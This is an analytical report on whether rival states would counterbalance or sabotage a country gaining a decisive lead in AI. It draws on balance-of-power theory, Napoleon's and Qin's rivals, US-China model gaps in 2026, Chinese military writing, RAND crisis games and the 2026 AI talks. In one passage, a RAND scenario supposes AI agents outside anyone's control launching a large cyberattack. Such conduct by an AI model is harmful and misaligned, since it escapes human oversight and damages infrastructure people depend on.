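# Counterbalancing and preventive sabotage by rival states as a limit on AI dominance

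## The question and the theory behind it

States counterbalance to keep another state from growing strong enough to dominate them. They arm, form alliances, and sometimes attack while an attack can still work. According to EBSCO's *Balance of Power*, the treaties of Utrecht, which settled the War of the Spanish Succession in the early eighteenth century, already treated a balance among the powers as a condition of peace. Writers on artificial intelligence have returned to the idea because a state with a large enough lead in AI might gain economic and military power far faster than earlier rising powers did. They disagree about whether its rivals could respond effectively.

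Some think rivals would stop any one actor from achieving dominance through AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and will disable any project that threatens to produce one, a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He expects coalitions to form against any would-be hegemon, and he doubts that self-improving AI would double its abilities quickly enough to leave competitors behind, given the physical limits on building hardware and the narrow margins between competitors. He is writing about AI agents in general, so his argument applies to governments only to the extent that governments with AI behave the same way.

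The opposing view is that if AI systems take over AI research, the leader could be out of reach before other governments decide what to do. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They write that automated research could let the leader outpace rivals even without an intelligence explosion, and that the first mover's advantage might then last for years or indefinitely. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union will never catch up if advanced models can rapidly improve themselves and still need huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital.

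Hendrycks and colleagues hold that rivals will prevent dominance, but also that a fast enough project could escape them. The two claims are consistent only if rivals act early, based on what a project might become and before it has shown what it can do. Much of the disagreement is about whether governments would do that.

### Four terms

Unipolarity is a distribution of power in which one state is so far ahead that no rival or likely coalition can match it. A decisive strategic advantage is a much larger lead, enough for one actor to get its way against all others and keep that position. The world was unipolar after 1991, but the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage. It could not dictate to Russia or China, and it failed to keep North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

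Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar distinction. An AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure might give its owner "subnuclear dominance", meaning the owner could subdue its adversaries in most disputes but would still have to fear their nuclear forces. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that fear, for instance because AI had found every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or had made missile defence work. Rivals would then be subject to the leader's will. This is nearly the same as a decisive strategic advantage.

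Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and estimates of it differ widely. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors fully autonomously rather than just helping human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running ten thousand copies of an AI system that does world-class research at a hundred times the human pace. Together, the copies would do the work of a million researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume that progress would go a million times faster, presumably because experiments need chips and time however many researchers there are. Their cautious case is a tenfold overall speedup, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

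### Why states check a leader

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave balance-of-power theory its standard modern form in 1979. He started from the absence of a world government. A state under attack has no police to call, so it must provide for its own safety, a condition Waltz called self-help. Governments therefore have to care about relative gains. A new technology that enriches two countries can still endanger the one it enriches less, because the other may later spend the difference on weapons.

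Waltz assumed little about motives except that states want at least to survive and at most to rule everyone else. The strongest state's aims may change, so the others have reason to guard against its strength whatever it wants now. A balance can form without any state aiming for one, because each state looks after itself and the strongest is the most likely to threaten the others.

States can balance against a stronger state internally, by building up their own economic, technical or military strength, or externally, by allying with others. Which method dominates depends on the number of great powers. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Waltz held that balancing is mainly internal when there are only two great powers. This is because there is no third power to offset a shift between them. Segal describes AI as currently a two-power world, with forty notable models from the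 United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. If Waltz was right, China's main response to an American lead should be to build its own chips, data centres and models, with alliances playing a much smaller part.

The theory also gives a reason to expect copying. States that compete for survival tend to adopt whatever worked for the most successful among them, even when their political systems have little in common. For most of military history, copying meant building the same ship or gun. Software is easier to copy than a battleship, and this may be the main way AI favours followers.

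Waltz's simplifying assumption that each state is a single actor fits AI badly, because private companies hold most of the American lead. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. In China, he says, the Communist Party controls long-term strategy even where companies' interests differ from the state's. A rival government looking at the United States therefore has to judge both how capable the companies' systems are and whether Washington could direct them. It might mistake commercial competition for a national bid for dominance, or a national bid for commercial competition.

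Stephen Walt, another American scholar, objected in the 1980s that power alone is a poor guide to which states become allies. He examined the alliance policies of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan and concluded that states balance against the state that threatens them most, which may not be the strongest. He defined threat as a combination of overall power, geographic nearness, offensive capability and perceived intentions.

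AI changes how much each of these factors matters. Distance should matter less, since a cyberattack can cross an ocean as easily as a border. Offensive capability becomes harder to judge, because a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker, and a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show which use its owner intends. Perceived intentions therefore play a large role. Hendrycks and colleagues single out a proposal by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They argue that China would respond to such a project. A state that reached the same capability through commercial products, and shared some of the benefits, might alarm its rivals much less.

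If Walt is right, resistance to an AI leader is not automatic, and a leader that other governments regard as harmless could draw far ahead with little opposition. Waltz would presumably reply that good intentions offer the least assurance here, because a state with a decisive advantage could change its mind and nobody could hold it to its earlier promises. Both arguments seem sound to a point. Governments probably respond to reputation and rhetoric while the lead looks reversible, and they have more reason to look at raw capability once it no longer does.

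Some states bandwagon, meaning they side with the stronger state instead of opposing it, for protection or a share of the gains. Waltz and Walt both thought this was uncommon among states that have a real choice, though other scholars dispute their reading of the historical record. In AI, a small country that cannot train its own frontier models may prefer guaranteed access to the leader's models over opposing the leader.

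A preventive attack is meant to stop a future shift in power, whereas a pre-emptive attack answers an assault thought to be imminent. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. That attack would have been preventive, because the worry was about what China would be able to do later. Balancing strengthens the states that fear the leader, while a preventive attack weakens the leader itself. A preventive attack may be the only option left for a state that has no hope of catching up by its own efforts.

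### From a lead to a response

Together, these ideas describe a sequence of events. One state gains a lead in AI, and rival governments notice it and judge it dangerous. They build up their own strength, form alliances, copy the technology or attack. The leader then responds, perhaps by hiding its work, hardening its data centres, reassuring other states or going faster.

The chain can break at any link. A company may make its most important advance in private, and nobody outside learns of it. A government may notice and wrongly conclude that the advance is just another product. It may judge correctly and lack the chips, the allies or the nerve to respond. And a response that would have been adequate may come too late, which is the possibility that divides the two camps. Counting from the moment the lead opens, rivals succeed in time only if

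time to notice + time to decide + time for the response to take effect < time until the lead becomes decisive.

The responses differ most in how long they take to work. Building a chip industry takes many years. Copying a model whose trained parameters are public can take days, although a state still needs the hardware to run it and the institutions to use it. A preventive attack slows the leader without strengthening the saboteur. If sabotage sets the leader's project back by six months, every other response has six more months to take effect. The responses can therefore complement each other, and a short delay that would be useless alone might greatly help a rival that is already close behind.

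The leader can respond with secrecy, which lengthens the time rivals need to notice, and with an intelligence recursion, if one is possible, which shortens the time until the lead becomes decisive.

Waltz's theory does not supply any of these durations. As he accepted, it leads us to expect that states will restore a disrupted balance some day, but it does not predict when. That gap was tolerable for most of history, because the economic and military growth behind a rising power took decades, but it is serious if power could shift within a year or two.

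Counterbalancing limits AI dominance if it keeps the leader from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, even if the leader stays ahead in AI permanently. A country several years behind might still prevent that advantage with nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate (a second-strike capability), provided the leader's AI had not found a way to neutralise them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which an American project outpaces China and keeps control of a recursion, but produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. Global power shifts little, though Beijing treats the attempt as a severe escalation.

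A ceiling in this sense is compatible with unipolarity. One state could become far stronger than any coalition of the others and still be unable to make them obey. So evidence that counterbalancing prevents a decisive advantage would not be evidence that it prevents unipolarity, which the other states might find very unpleasant.

The limit also has to hold all the time. A decisive advantage includes the ability to keep that advantage, so a single lapse could be final. Delaying a project by a year helps only if rivals use the year to achieve something lasting, such as catching up, securing their nuclear forces or reaching an agreement with the leader.

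### The gap in late 2026

Chinese AI models trail American ones by a matter of months. The newest estimate, from 27 November, is that they may fall up to nine months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, connects this with export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy part of its ability. Nine months is the top of a range and partly a forecast, but it is close to what others have measured. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July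 the gap briefly seemed to have closed when Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests, prompting Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 did much worse than American models on hacking tasks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent in October, a figure that does not convert into months.

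These figures all describe models that outsiders could test. If American companies are holding back stronger systems than Chinese companies are, the true gap is longer.

The gap in ability that a nine-month lag represents depends on the pace of progress. Suppose that an American developer begins an intelligence recursion with the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues use as their cautious case, and that a Chinese developer, still working at the old pace, reaches the same starting point nine months later. By then the leader has made as much progress as ninety months at the old pace would have produced. The follower is still nine months behind by the calendar, but its gap in ability is now equal to about seven and a half years of ordinary progress. This calculation assumes that the speedup lasts all nine months and that the follower does not copy, steal or sabotage anything in the meantime.

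## How often states have balanced against a leading power

Waltz expected other states to oppose any state that gathered too much power. In 1988 he wrote, "In international politics, success leads to failure." *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) quotes this line as typical of scholars who think states usually balance. If they are right, a country that pulls far ahead in AI will meet resistance almost whatever it does, but if states balance only under certain conditions, resistance will depend on whether an AI lead meets those conditions.

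Testing the prediction requires a definition of balancing, because states arm and form alliances for many reasons. Brooks and Wohlforth (2008), in *World Out of Balance*, count an action as balancing only if it is directed against a concentration of power and the state would not otherwise have taken it. A government that buys warships for a quarrel with a small neighbour is therefore not balancing, even if the ships worry the strongest state. Scholars in this field use "hegemon" for a state strong enough to dominate the rest and "potential hegemon" for a state that may soon become one.

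### Europe and the rest of the world

Europe since 1495 is the theory's best case. Historians often date the modern European system of states from that year, when an alliance formed against the French invasion of Italy. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that the great powers systematically balanced against leading land powers only when those powers came close to dominating Europe.

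Levy and Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) examined five centuries of alliances and found that coalitions formed much less often against the leading sea power than against the leading land power. These coalitions became fewer and smaller as the sea power grew more dominant, and states allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking land from other great powers. Sea powers probably also provoked less opposition because a navy can blockade a continental state but cannot occupy its capital.

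Balance-of-power theory does worst outside Europe. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, assembled eight case studies, including the Assyrian empire, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China's Warring States and pre-Columbian America. They chose these systems because scholars had built the theory from European history, so more European cases could not show that it holds elsewhere. To be generous to the theory, they asked not only whether each system ended up balanced but also whether states had tried to balance by allying, arming or copying the leader's methods. The theory would have failed on outcomes alone, since hegemony was the usual outcome in their cases.

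The eight cases are a poor guide to how often balancing fails, because a list like this overrepresents famous empires. They are good evidence that it can fail repeatedly and in very different places. Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject and concluded in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, that the stronger versions of the theory cannot be reconciled with the evidence. He thought a weak version might be, but only if it separates what states do from how the system turns out, so that states may try to balance against a leading power without producing a balance.

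Balancing may have worked better in Europe because new powers kept arriving from its edges, an explanation from the historian Ludwig Dehio that Kaufman and colleagues discuss. Russia and later the United States helped oppose states that the old European powers could no longer contain. A worldwide contest over AI has no outside powers left to bring in.

### The coalitions against Napoleon

European states formed seven coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France between 1792 and 1815, and France defeated the first five. In 1805 Prussia stayed neutral while Napoleon beat Austria and Russia at Austerlitz. Prussia went to war the following year without Austria and lost most of its army within weeks. Austria fought again in 1809 with British money but no other continental great power as an ally, and lost. By 1812 Prussia and Austria were supplying troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia.

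The destruction of Napoleon's army in Russia led Prussia to switch sides early in 1813 and Austria to follow in August. Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria were now all fighting France together for the first time since Napoleon took power. The allies agreed to retreat from any army Napoleon led himself and to attack those led by his marshals. They beat him at Leipzig in October. At Chaumont in March 1814, each of the four promised to provide 150,000 troops and not to make a separate peace, and Britain also promised a subsidy of £5 million. They took Paris later that month.

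The coalition defeated Napoleon, but only after two decades of failures and his disastrous invasion of Russia. Its success also depended on the losers surviving to try again. Austria made peace after defeat four times between 1797 and 1809 and still had an army in 1813. A state with a decisive strategic advantage in AI would presumably not let its rivals recover in this way.

### How Qin defeated its rivals

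China before 221 BCE was a system of independent states that fought, allied and exchanged envoys much as European states later did. For three centuries, these states balanced against leading powers, as Waltz would expect. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) describes how an alliance led by Qi checked Chu in 656 BCE, Jin checked Chu again in 632, Qi stopped Wei in the fourth century, and an alliance broke Qi itself in 284. Qin then conquered all the other states.

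Qin was behind its rivals in 356 BCE, when it began reforms modelled on those of earlier leaders, especially Wei, and carried them further. It replaced nobles with appointed officials, governed down to the individual household, gave land to registered men and taxed them heavily, and conscripted everyone it could. Qin overtook the states it had copied, whereas Waltz expected this sort of copying to keep states level. Qin started 7 percent of the wars involving great powers in the three centuries before the reforms and 54 percent of them afterwards.

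The six rival states understood the case for uniting, and from the 330s some people at their courts argued for an alliance against Qin. But Qin fought fifty-one wars of expansion, and its rivals responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat it without doing lasting damage. Meanwhile, the six kept attacking one another. Twenty-seven of the period's ninety-five great-power wars involved fighting among them, and Hui thinks this figure understates how much they fought, because she left out wars between states that had already lost great-power status.

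Qin worked hard to keep its rivals apart. In 312 BCE Chu and Qi, the two strongest states, were allies. Qin offered Chu's king 600 li of territory (a li is about half a kilometre) to abandon Qi. The king agreed, but Qin gave him only six li. He attacked Qin in anger and lost badly, and Qi did not help him. In 247 BCE an alliance led by a Wei general defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and no effective alliance formed against Qin again.

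The rival states' delay in recognizing the threat from Qin did at least as much harm as bribery. For decades Qi looked more dangerous, and Qin could plausibly say that its reforms were meant only to restore its old standing. Hui writes that Qin became the unmistakable threat in 284 BCE, seventy-two years after the reforms began, when the coalition had already balanced against Qi and ruined it. By then, several of the states that might have stopped Qin were badly weakened.

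Hui's comparison also suggests that Europe escaped a conquest like Qin's partly because the rulers who sought to dominate it administered their states badly. They often hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices, which raised armies quickly but weakened their states later. If so, balance-of-power theory overstates the role of coalitions in preventing conquest.

### Why states fail to balance

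Containing a hegemon protects every threatened state, including those that did not help. If five states would all be safer with a sixth contained, and any four could contain it, each of the five would prefer to be the one that stays out. This is free-riding. Scholars call it buck-passing when a state deliberately leaves the work to a particular other state, as Prussia did in 1805 and Austria did in 1806. Brooks and Wohlforth note that John Mearsheimer, a realist who expects great powers to compete fiercely, reviewed two centuries of their behaviour and concluded that they "seem clearly to prefer buck-passing to balancing". They also cite a 2007 study by Wohlforth and others of eight historical systems over 2,000 years, which found that free-riding was a common cause of failure to balance, even where balance-of-power theory should have worked best.

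Defenders of the theory reply that a hegemon's neighbours will fight even if distant states do not, because they would be attacked first and can defend their own territory with relatively few resources. This seems right up to a point, though several of Qin's neighbours preferred taking land from each other to fighting Qin.

States that agree to act together still have to decide who leads, who pays and what the plan is. Equals rarely agree on a leader. NATO's members did agree on one, and Brooks and Wohlforth attribute the alliance's success to two unusual advantages that a coalition against the United States would lack. The United States was strong enough to lead the alliance and tolerate free-riding by its members, and the Soviet Union was a serious competitor mainly in conventional land forces.

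All of this treats each state as a single actor with clear goals. Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* (2006) instead uses domestic politics to explain underbalancing, which is when a state fails to respond to a real threat, or responds too weakly, despite having the means. Leaders may disagree about whether there is a threat, or agree that there is one but be too divided into factions to settle on a response. The public may refuse to make the necessary sacrifices, and a weak government may fear that asking for them will bring it down. France in the 1930s had several of these problems at once, and many of its politicians feared their domestic opponents more than they feared Germany.

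Domestic politics can also slow internal balancing, even though it requires no allies. Kaufman and colleagues point out that reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt someone powerful inside it, who then resists them.

### Too strong to balance

After the Soviet Union collapsed, most scholars in the 1990s expected American dominance to end soon as other great powers emerged and restored a balance, according to Monteiro in *Unrest Assured* (2011). Wohlforth disagreed in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). He argued that unipolarity was durable and peaceful, and that the main danger to it was the United States losing interest in the rest of the world.

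Brooks and Wohlforth later developed this into an argument about a threshold. They argue that balance-of-power theory describes how states try to prevent a hegemon from rising, and doesn't apply to a hegemon already in place. A leader's growing power provokes more opposition until it passes the threshold. Further growth then provokes less, because the coalition needed to match the leader gets larger and harder to form, and each member has more to lose by joining.

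By their figures, the United States spent $529 billion on defence in 2006, while the other six major powers (China, Japan, Germany, Russia, France and Britain) spent about $277 billion between them. All six together would have had to nearly double their spending to match it, and four of them were American allies. China and Russia alone would have had to spend more than six times as much as they did. The United States spent only about 4 percent of its national income on defence, against an average of 7.5 percent during the Cold War, so it could have answered any challenge by spending more. Its share of the major powers' defence spending had risen from 47 percent in 1991 to 66 percent in 2006.

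Christopher Layne was the most persistent critic. In 1993 he predicted that unipolarity would give way to several great powers by about 2010. He returned to the argument in 2006, citing an apparently unbroken pattern in modern history in which hegemons provoke the other great powers and lose to them. But that pattern comes from cases such as Napoleon's, in which the hegemon was still trying to establish itself. Brooks and Wohlforth, for their part, are generalising from one case, since by their own account no earlier state in the modern system had a comparable lead. It is therefore hard to say how large a lead must be to prevent balancing.

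Robert Pape and T. V. Paul argued in 2005 that balancing had begun in a milder form, soft balancing, in which states used diplomacy and other non-military means to frustrate American policy without forming an alliance against it. The usual examples come from the Iraq war of 2003, when France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from its territory, but the invasion went ahead. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander objected, as Kaufman and colleagues report, that soft balancing is just ordinary diplomatic friction. Brooks and Wohlforth tested the cases and found that other motives explained them better than balancing did. Even if Pape is right about motives, this sort of obstruction would do little to stop a state from building a data centre.

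The debate continued in 2023, when Brooks and Wohlforth argued in *The Myth of Multipolarity* that American primacy persists despite China's rise. A reply on the Cato Institute's website argued that the United States already faces counterbalancing pressure, since policymakers doubt that a defence budget of nearly $1 trillion can meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at once. Layne may therefore have been right to predict balancing but expected it too soon. However, China would surely have wanted to grow rich whether or not the United States dominated the world, so much of its rise is not balancing in the strict sense. Either way, a delay of three decades is discouraging for anyone hoping that balancing will restrain an AI leader.

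Levy and Thompson argue that no coalition formed against the United States after 1991 because it is a sea power, and states seldom combine against sea powers. This explanation and Brooks and Wohlforth's fit the same facts but have different implications for AI. If Levy and Thompson are right, an American AI lead that began to look like a bid for conquest would still provoke a coalition, whereas if Brooks and Wohlforth are right, it might not, because resistance would by then be too difficult.

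### What an AI lead changes

An AI leader takes no territory, at least at first, and other countries gain by buying access to its models. It resembles a leading sea power in this respect, and the historical record suggests that many states would rather do business with such a power than oppose it. The resemblance weakens as the technology improves. Other states could live with a dominant navy because it could not easily end their independence, but an AI system able to shut down a country's power grid or find its missile submarines could do so. The most dangerous kind of AI lead should therefore provoke the most balancing, provided that governments recognise the danger before anyone has used such a system.

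Distance used to protect states too. Armies grow weaker and more expensive to supply as they move away from home, which is why theorists such as Robert Gilpin expected expansion to become unprofitable at some point. Qin got around this by seizing nearby land and using it as a base for the next advance. A cyberattack doesn't need nearby bases, so there are no frontline states, which were the most likely to resist because they were exposed.

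An AI lead that grows inside private companies is easier to mistake for ordinary business than the conscription and marching armies that Qin's rivals could see. The companies' customers in rival countries may also lobby against measures that would cut off their access. Schweller's conditions for underbalancing, that leaders disagree about whether there is a threat and are unwilling to impose burdens, seem likely to hold in many countries.

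The old coalitions failed largely because each member hoped that another would do the work. In a two-power contest, China has no other state to leave the work to, which makes balancing more likely. Most of the record of failed coalitions therefore has little bearing on whether China would respond to an American lead, though it suggests that China should not count on much help.

How quickly a state pulls ahead may matter more than any of this. Brooks and Wohlforth expected American primacy to last partly because relative power shifts slowly, and the United States has produced between a quarter and a third of the world's output for over a century. But their own case shows that a state can cross the threshold faster than that. *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002) describes how the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia's decline accelerated and Japan stagnated, all within about a decade. An intelligence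 recursion could let a state cross even faster, by strengthening the leader rather than weakening its rivals.

Napoleon's enemies took more than eight years to get from Austerlitz to the fall of Paris. If AI progress sped up tenfold, a leader could make eighty years' worth of ordinary progress in that time. A coalition that formed that slowly would be useless against such a leader, though it might be adequate against one whose lead stayed at several months of ordinary progress.

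## Whether rival governments would recognise the threat

A government that expects AI to remain a useful industrial technology has little reason to plan an attack because another country's models are nine months ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things its leaders would have to believe before they feared being overpowered: that AI can give a state a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use that advantage against them. Patell and Guest think governments will be uncertain about all three.

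A country may build chips and models simply to get richer, even if its government holds none of these beliefs. Crash programmes, alliances against the leader and sabotage are harder to explain without such beliefs.

### What Beijing wants from AI

The evidence about China depends partly on how one term is translated. Western writers usually use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much less ambitious idea. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026, quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, calls on the country to "explore pathways" towards 通用人工智能. The same passage promotes industry-specific models and the use of valuable applications to drive improvement. The phrase "explore pathways" slightly favours the ambitious reading, because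 Chinese companies already sell general-purpose models.

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who want to put AI to use across the economy. The government's AI+ plan of August 2025 fits this view, since its main targets are 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues instead that the Communist Party is pursuing both frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption, and that local governments have promoted AGI since 2020. The translator of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), a Chinese military article, objects that much of the Jamestown evidence consists of official documents whose term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, and that this second meaning fits better.

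Chinese companies are clearer than the country's leaders about pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." China could therefore end up with a serious AGI project while its leaders were mostly thinking about using AI in factories.

Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, tried to answer this question in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He tested four ways of interpreting China's interest in AGI and concluded that none was enough alone and that China's approach is "a messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI work as it guides Silicon Valley's, and Stokes thinks it may never do so.

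This debate is mostly about what China wants to build, which is only indirect evidence of what it fears, because a government with no AGI project of its own could still be alarmed by someone else's. Chinese military writing is more direct evidence of China's fears.

### What Chinese military writers have said

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In a Columbia University dissertation, W. Xiao studied more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published significantly more about military AI after AlphaGo appeared. To separate AlphaGo's effect from existing trends, Xiao used a synthetic control, a weighted blend of comparison cases used to estimate what would have happened without the event. Patell and Guest quote Xiao's finding that Chinese military researchers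 viewed private firms' abilities "as an extension of state capabilities".

The PLA's researchers drew conclusions about American state power from AlphaGo, even though it was built by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by an American company, and was not a US government project. This suggests that a rival would not wait for Washington to take over an AI company before treating the company's work as a national threat. But articles take little effort to write, and military researchers everywhere have reason to play up foreign achievements when they want money, so an increase in publications does not show that China's leaders were alarmed.

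Rong and Hu came closer to describing the threat that would provoke a response. Their article appeared in January 2025 in *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper. Both work at China's National Defense University, and Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They spell out the Chinese term once and then write "AGI" in Latin letters, so it is fairly clear that they mean artificial general intelligence rather than general-purpose AI.

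They reject the view that AI can only improve existing weapons, arguing that AGI would also speed up science and technology. In their view, AGI would favour attackers so strongly that the best defence would be to strike first, and when the sides are unequal, the weaker one might never get a chance to act. They end by urging readers to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary's AGI. Much of their argument resembles that of Americans who fear a decisive strategic advantage.

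Because the paper's editors check articles against the party's positions, publication shows that an officer could safely express these fears, but the article should not be read as policy. Its authors ask more questions than they answer, and they doubt that AGI could ever grasp the practical side of war. They also compare AI with cyberweapons, which they think turned out to be somewhat overrated. Their translator found no visible follow-up, and PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 moved on to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

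Other Chinese thinkers regard AGI as an American obsession. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di compares the American pursuit of AI to a quest for divine enlightenment. For China, he envisages a world that depends on its cheap AI exports. A government advised by people like Di would keep competing for customers and might not see an American lead as an emergency.

### American beliefs and the Chinese reaction to them

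A few officials with shared connections seem to have done the key work behind the export controls on advanced chips that the Biden administration imposed in October 2022, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched threats to human survival at Oxford. Senior members of the administration grew increasingly worried about AGI after ChatGPT came out that November. A great power can therefore begin to act on a threat before most of its government believes in it, if the people who do believe in it hold the right jobs.

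By 2026 American analysts were discussing attacks on Chinese AI data centres. CNAS advises the US government to run an exercise testing when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes wants officials to examine diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks, and military strikes on the data centres behind a Chinese system, including strikes before the system reaches AGI. He calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, as the French site Developpez.com reported in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama*. He also recommends AI diplomacy with China and better ways of tracking how close any country is to AGI.

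Stokes does not think AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. A government can evidently start planning for the threat before it is sure of it.

Chinese media reacted angrily. An article on the overseas Chinese site 华侨网 (2026), *鲁莽至极* ("Utterly reckless"), accused Stokes of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. It accepted that a think tank's report is not US government policy, but said such talk still poisons the atmosphere. Peng Jiahao, of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, took the proposal as a sign that America was rattled, according to the headline of 看看新闻全球眼 (2026), *人工智能专家* ("AI expert"). These journalists and this researcher were alarmed by the prospect of American bombing and treated AGI itself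 as hypothetical, though Chinese officials may think differently.

### How American players responded in RAND's exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes crisis games about AGI run by RAND, an American research organisation. Each game lasts two hours and requires no preparation from its ten to sixteen players, who are chosen for their careers and knowledge. They usually play senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor, and agree on advice for the president as a crisis unfolds over two turns.

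RAND ran one scenario, Two Moonshots, six times. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for government support.

The players first had difficulty judging whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company was right about its own system. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, which suggests they thought it could not yet do so. Many favoured more investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American companies, and some discussed giving the companies access to classified data.

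Beyond that, the players all saw the same intelligence but disagreed because of their own beliefs. Those who thought AGI would give a large advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that might destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity than about falling behind preferred an understanding with Beijing, even if it meant giving up some of the American lead.

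A second scenario, Robot Insurgency, began with a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. In the second turn, players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it. Over four runs, Smith and colleagues found that players wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government can therefore recognise that AI has become dangerous and still respond to the wrong culprit.

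The games are weak evidence about China. Americans played American officials, and a Chinese leadership with different information and habits might disagree along different lines or not at all. The players did not have to pay for a real programme or fight a real war. In Two Moonshots the organisers also gave them intelligence about the rival's project, which in reality might be the hardest thing to obtain. RAND's researchers use the games to learn what questions officials would ask and what plans they would need, and six runs are too few to support a forecast. The link between belief in a first-mover advantage and willingness to take risks is more credible, because one would expect it of any government.

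### The talks of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to begin talks between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a collection from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

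*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the American name doesn't show whether his administration expects machines far more capable than people.

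Remarks by Trump and Xi do not settle whether their governments would recognise the threat, because neither leader's remarks address one country using AI to overpower another. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissals of the idea that AI could threaten humanity with Xi's more measured statement that the technology must develop under human control. Trump could hold his view and still want to beat China to AI, and Xi could worry about control without expecting an American bid for dominance.

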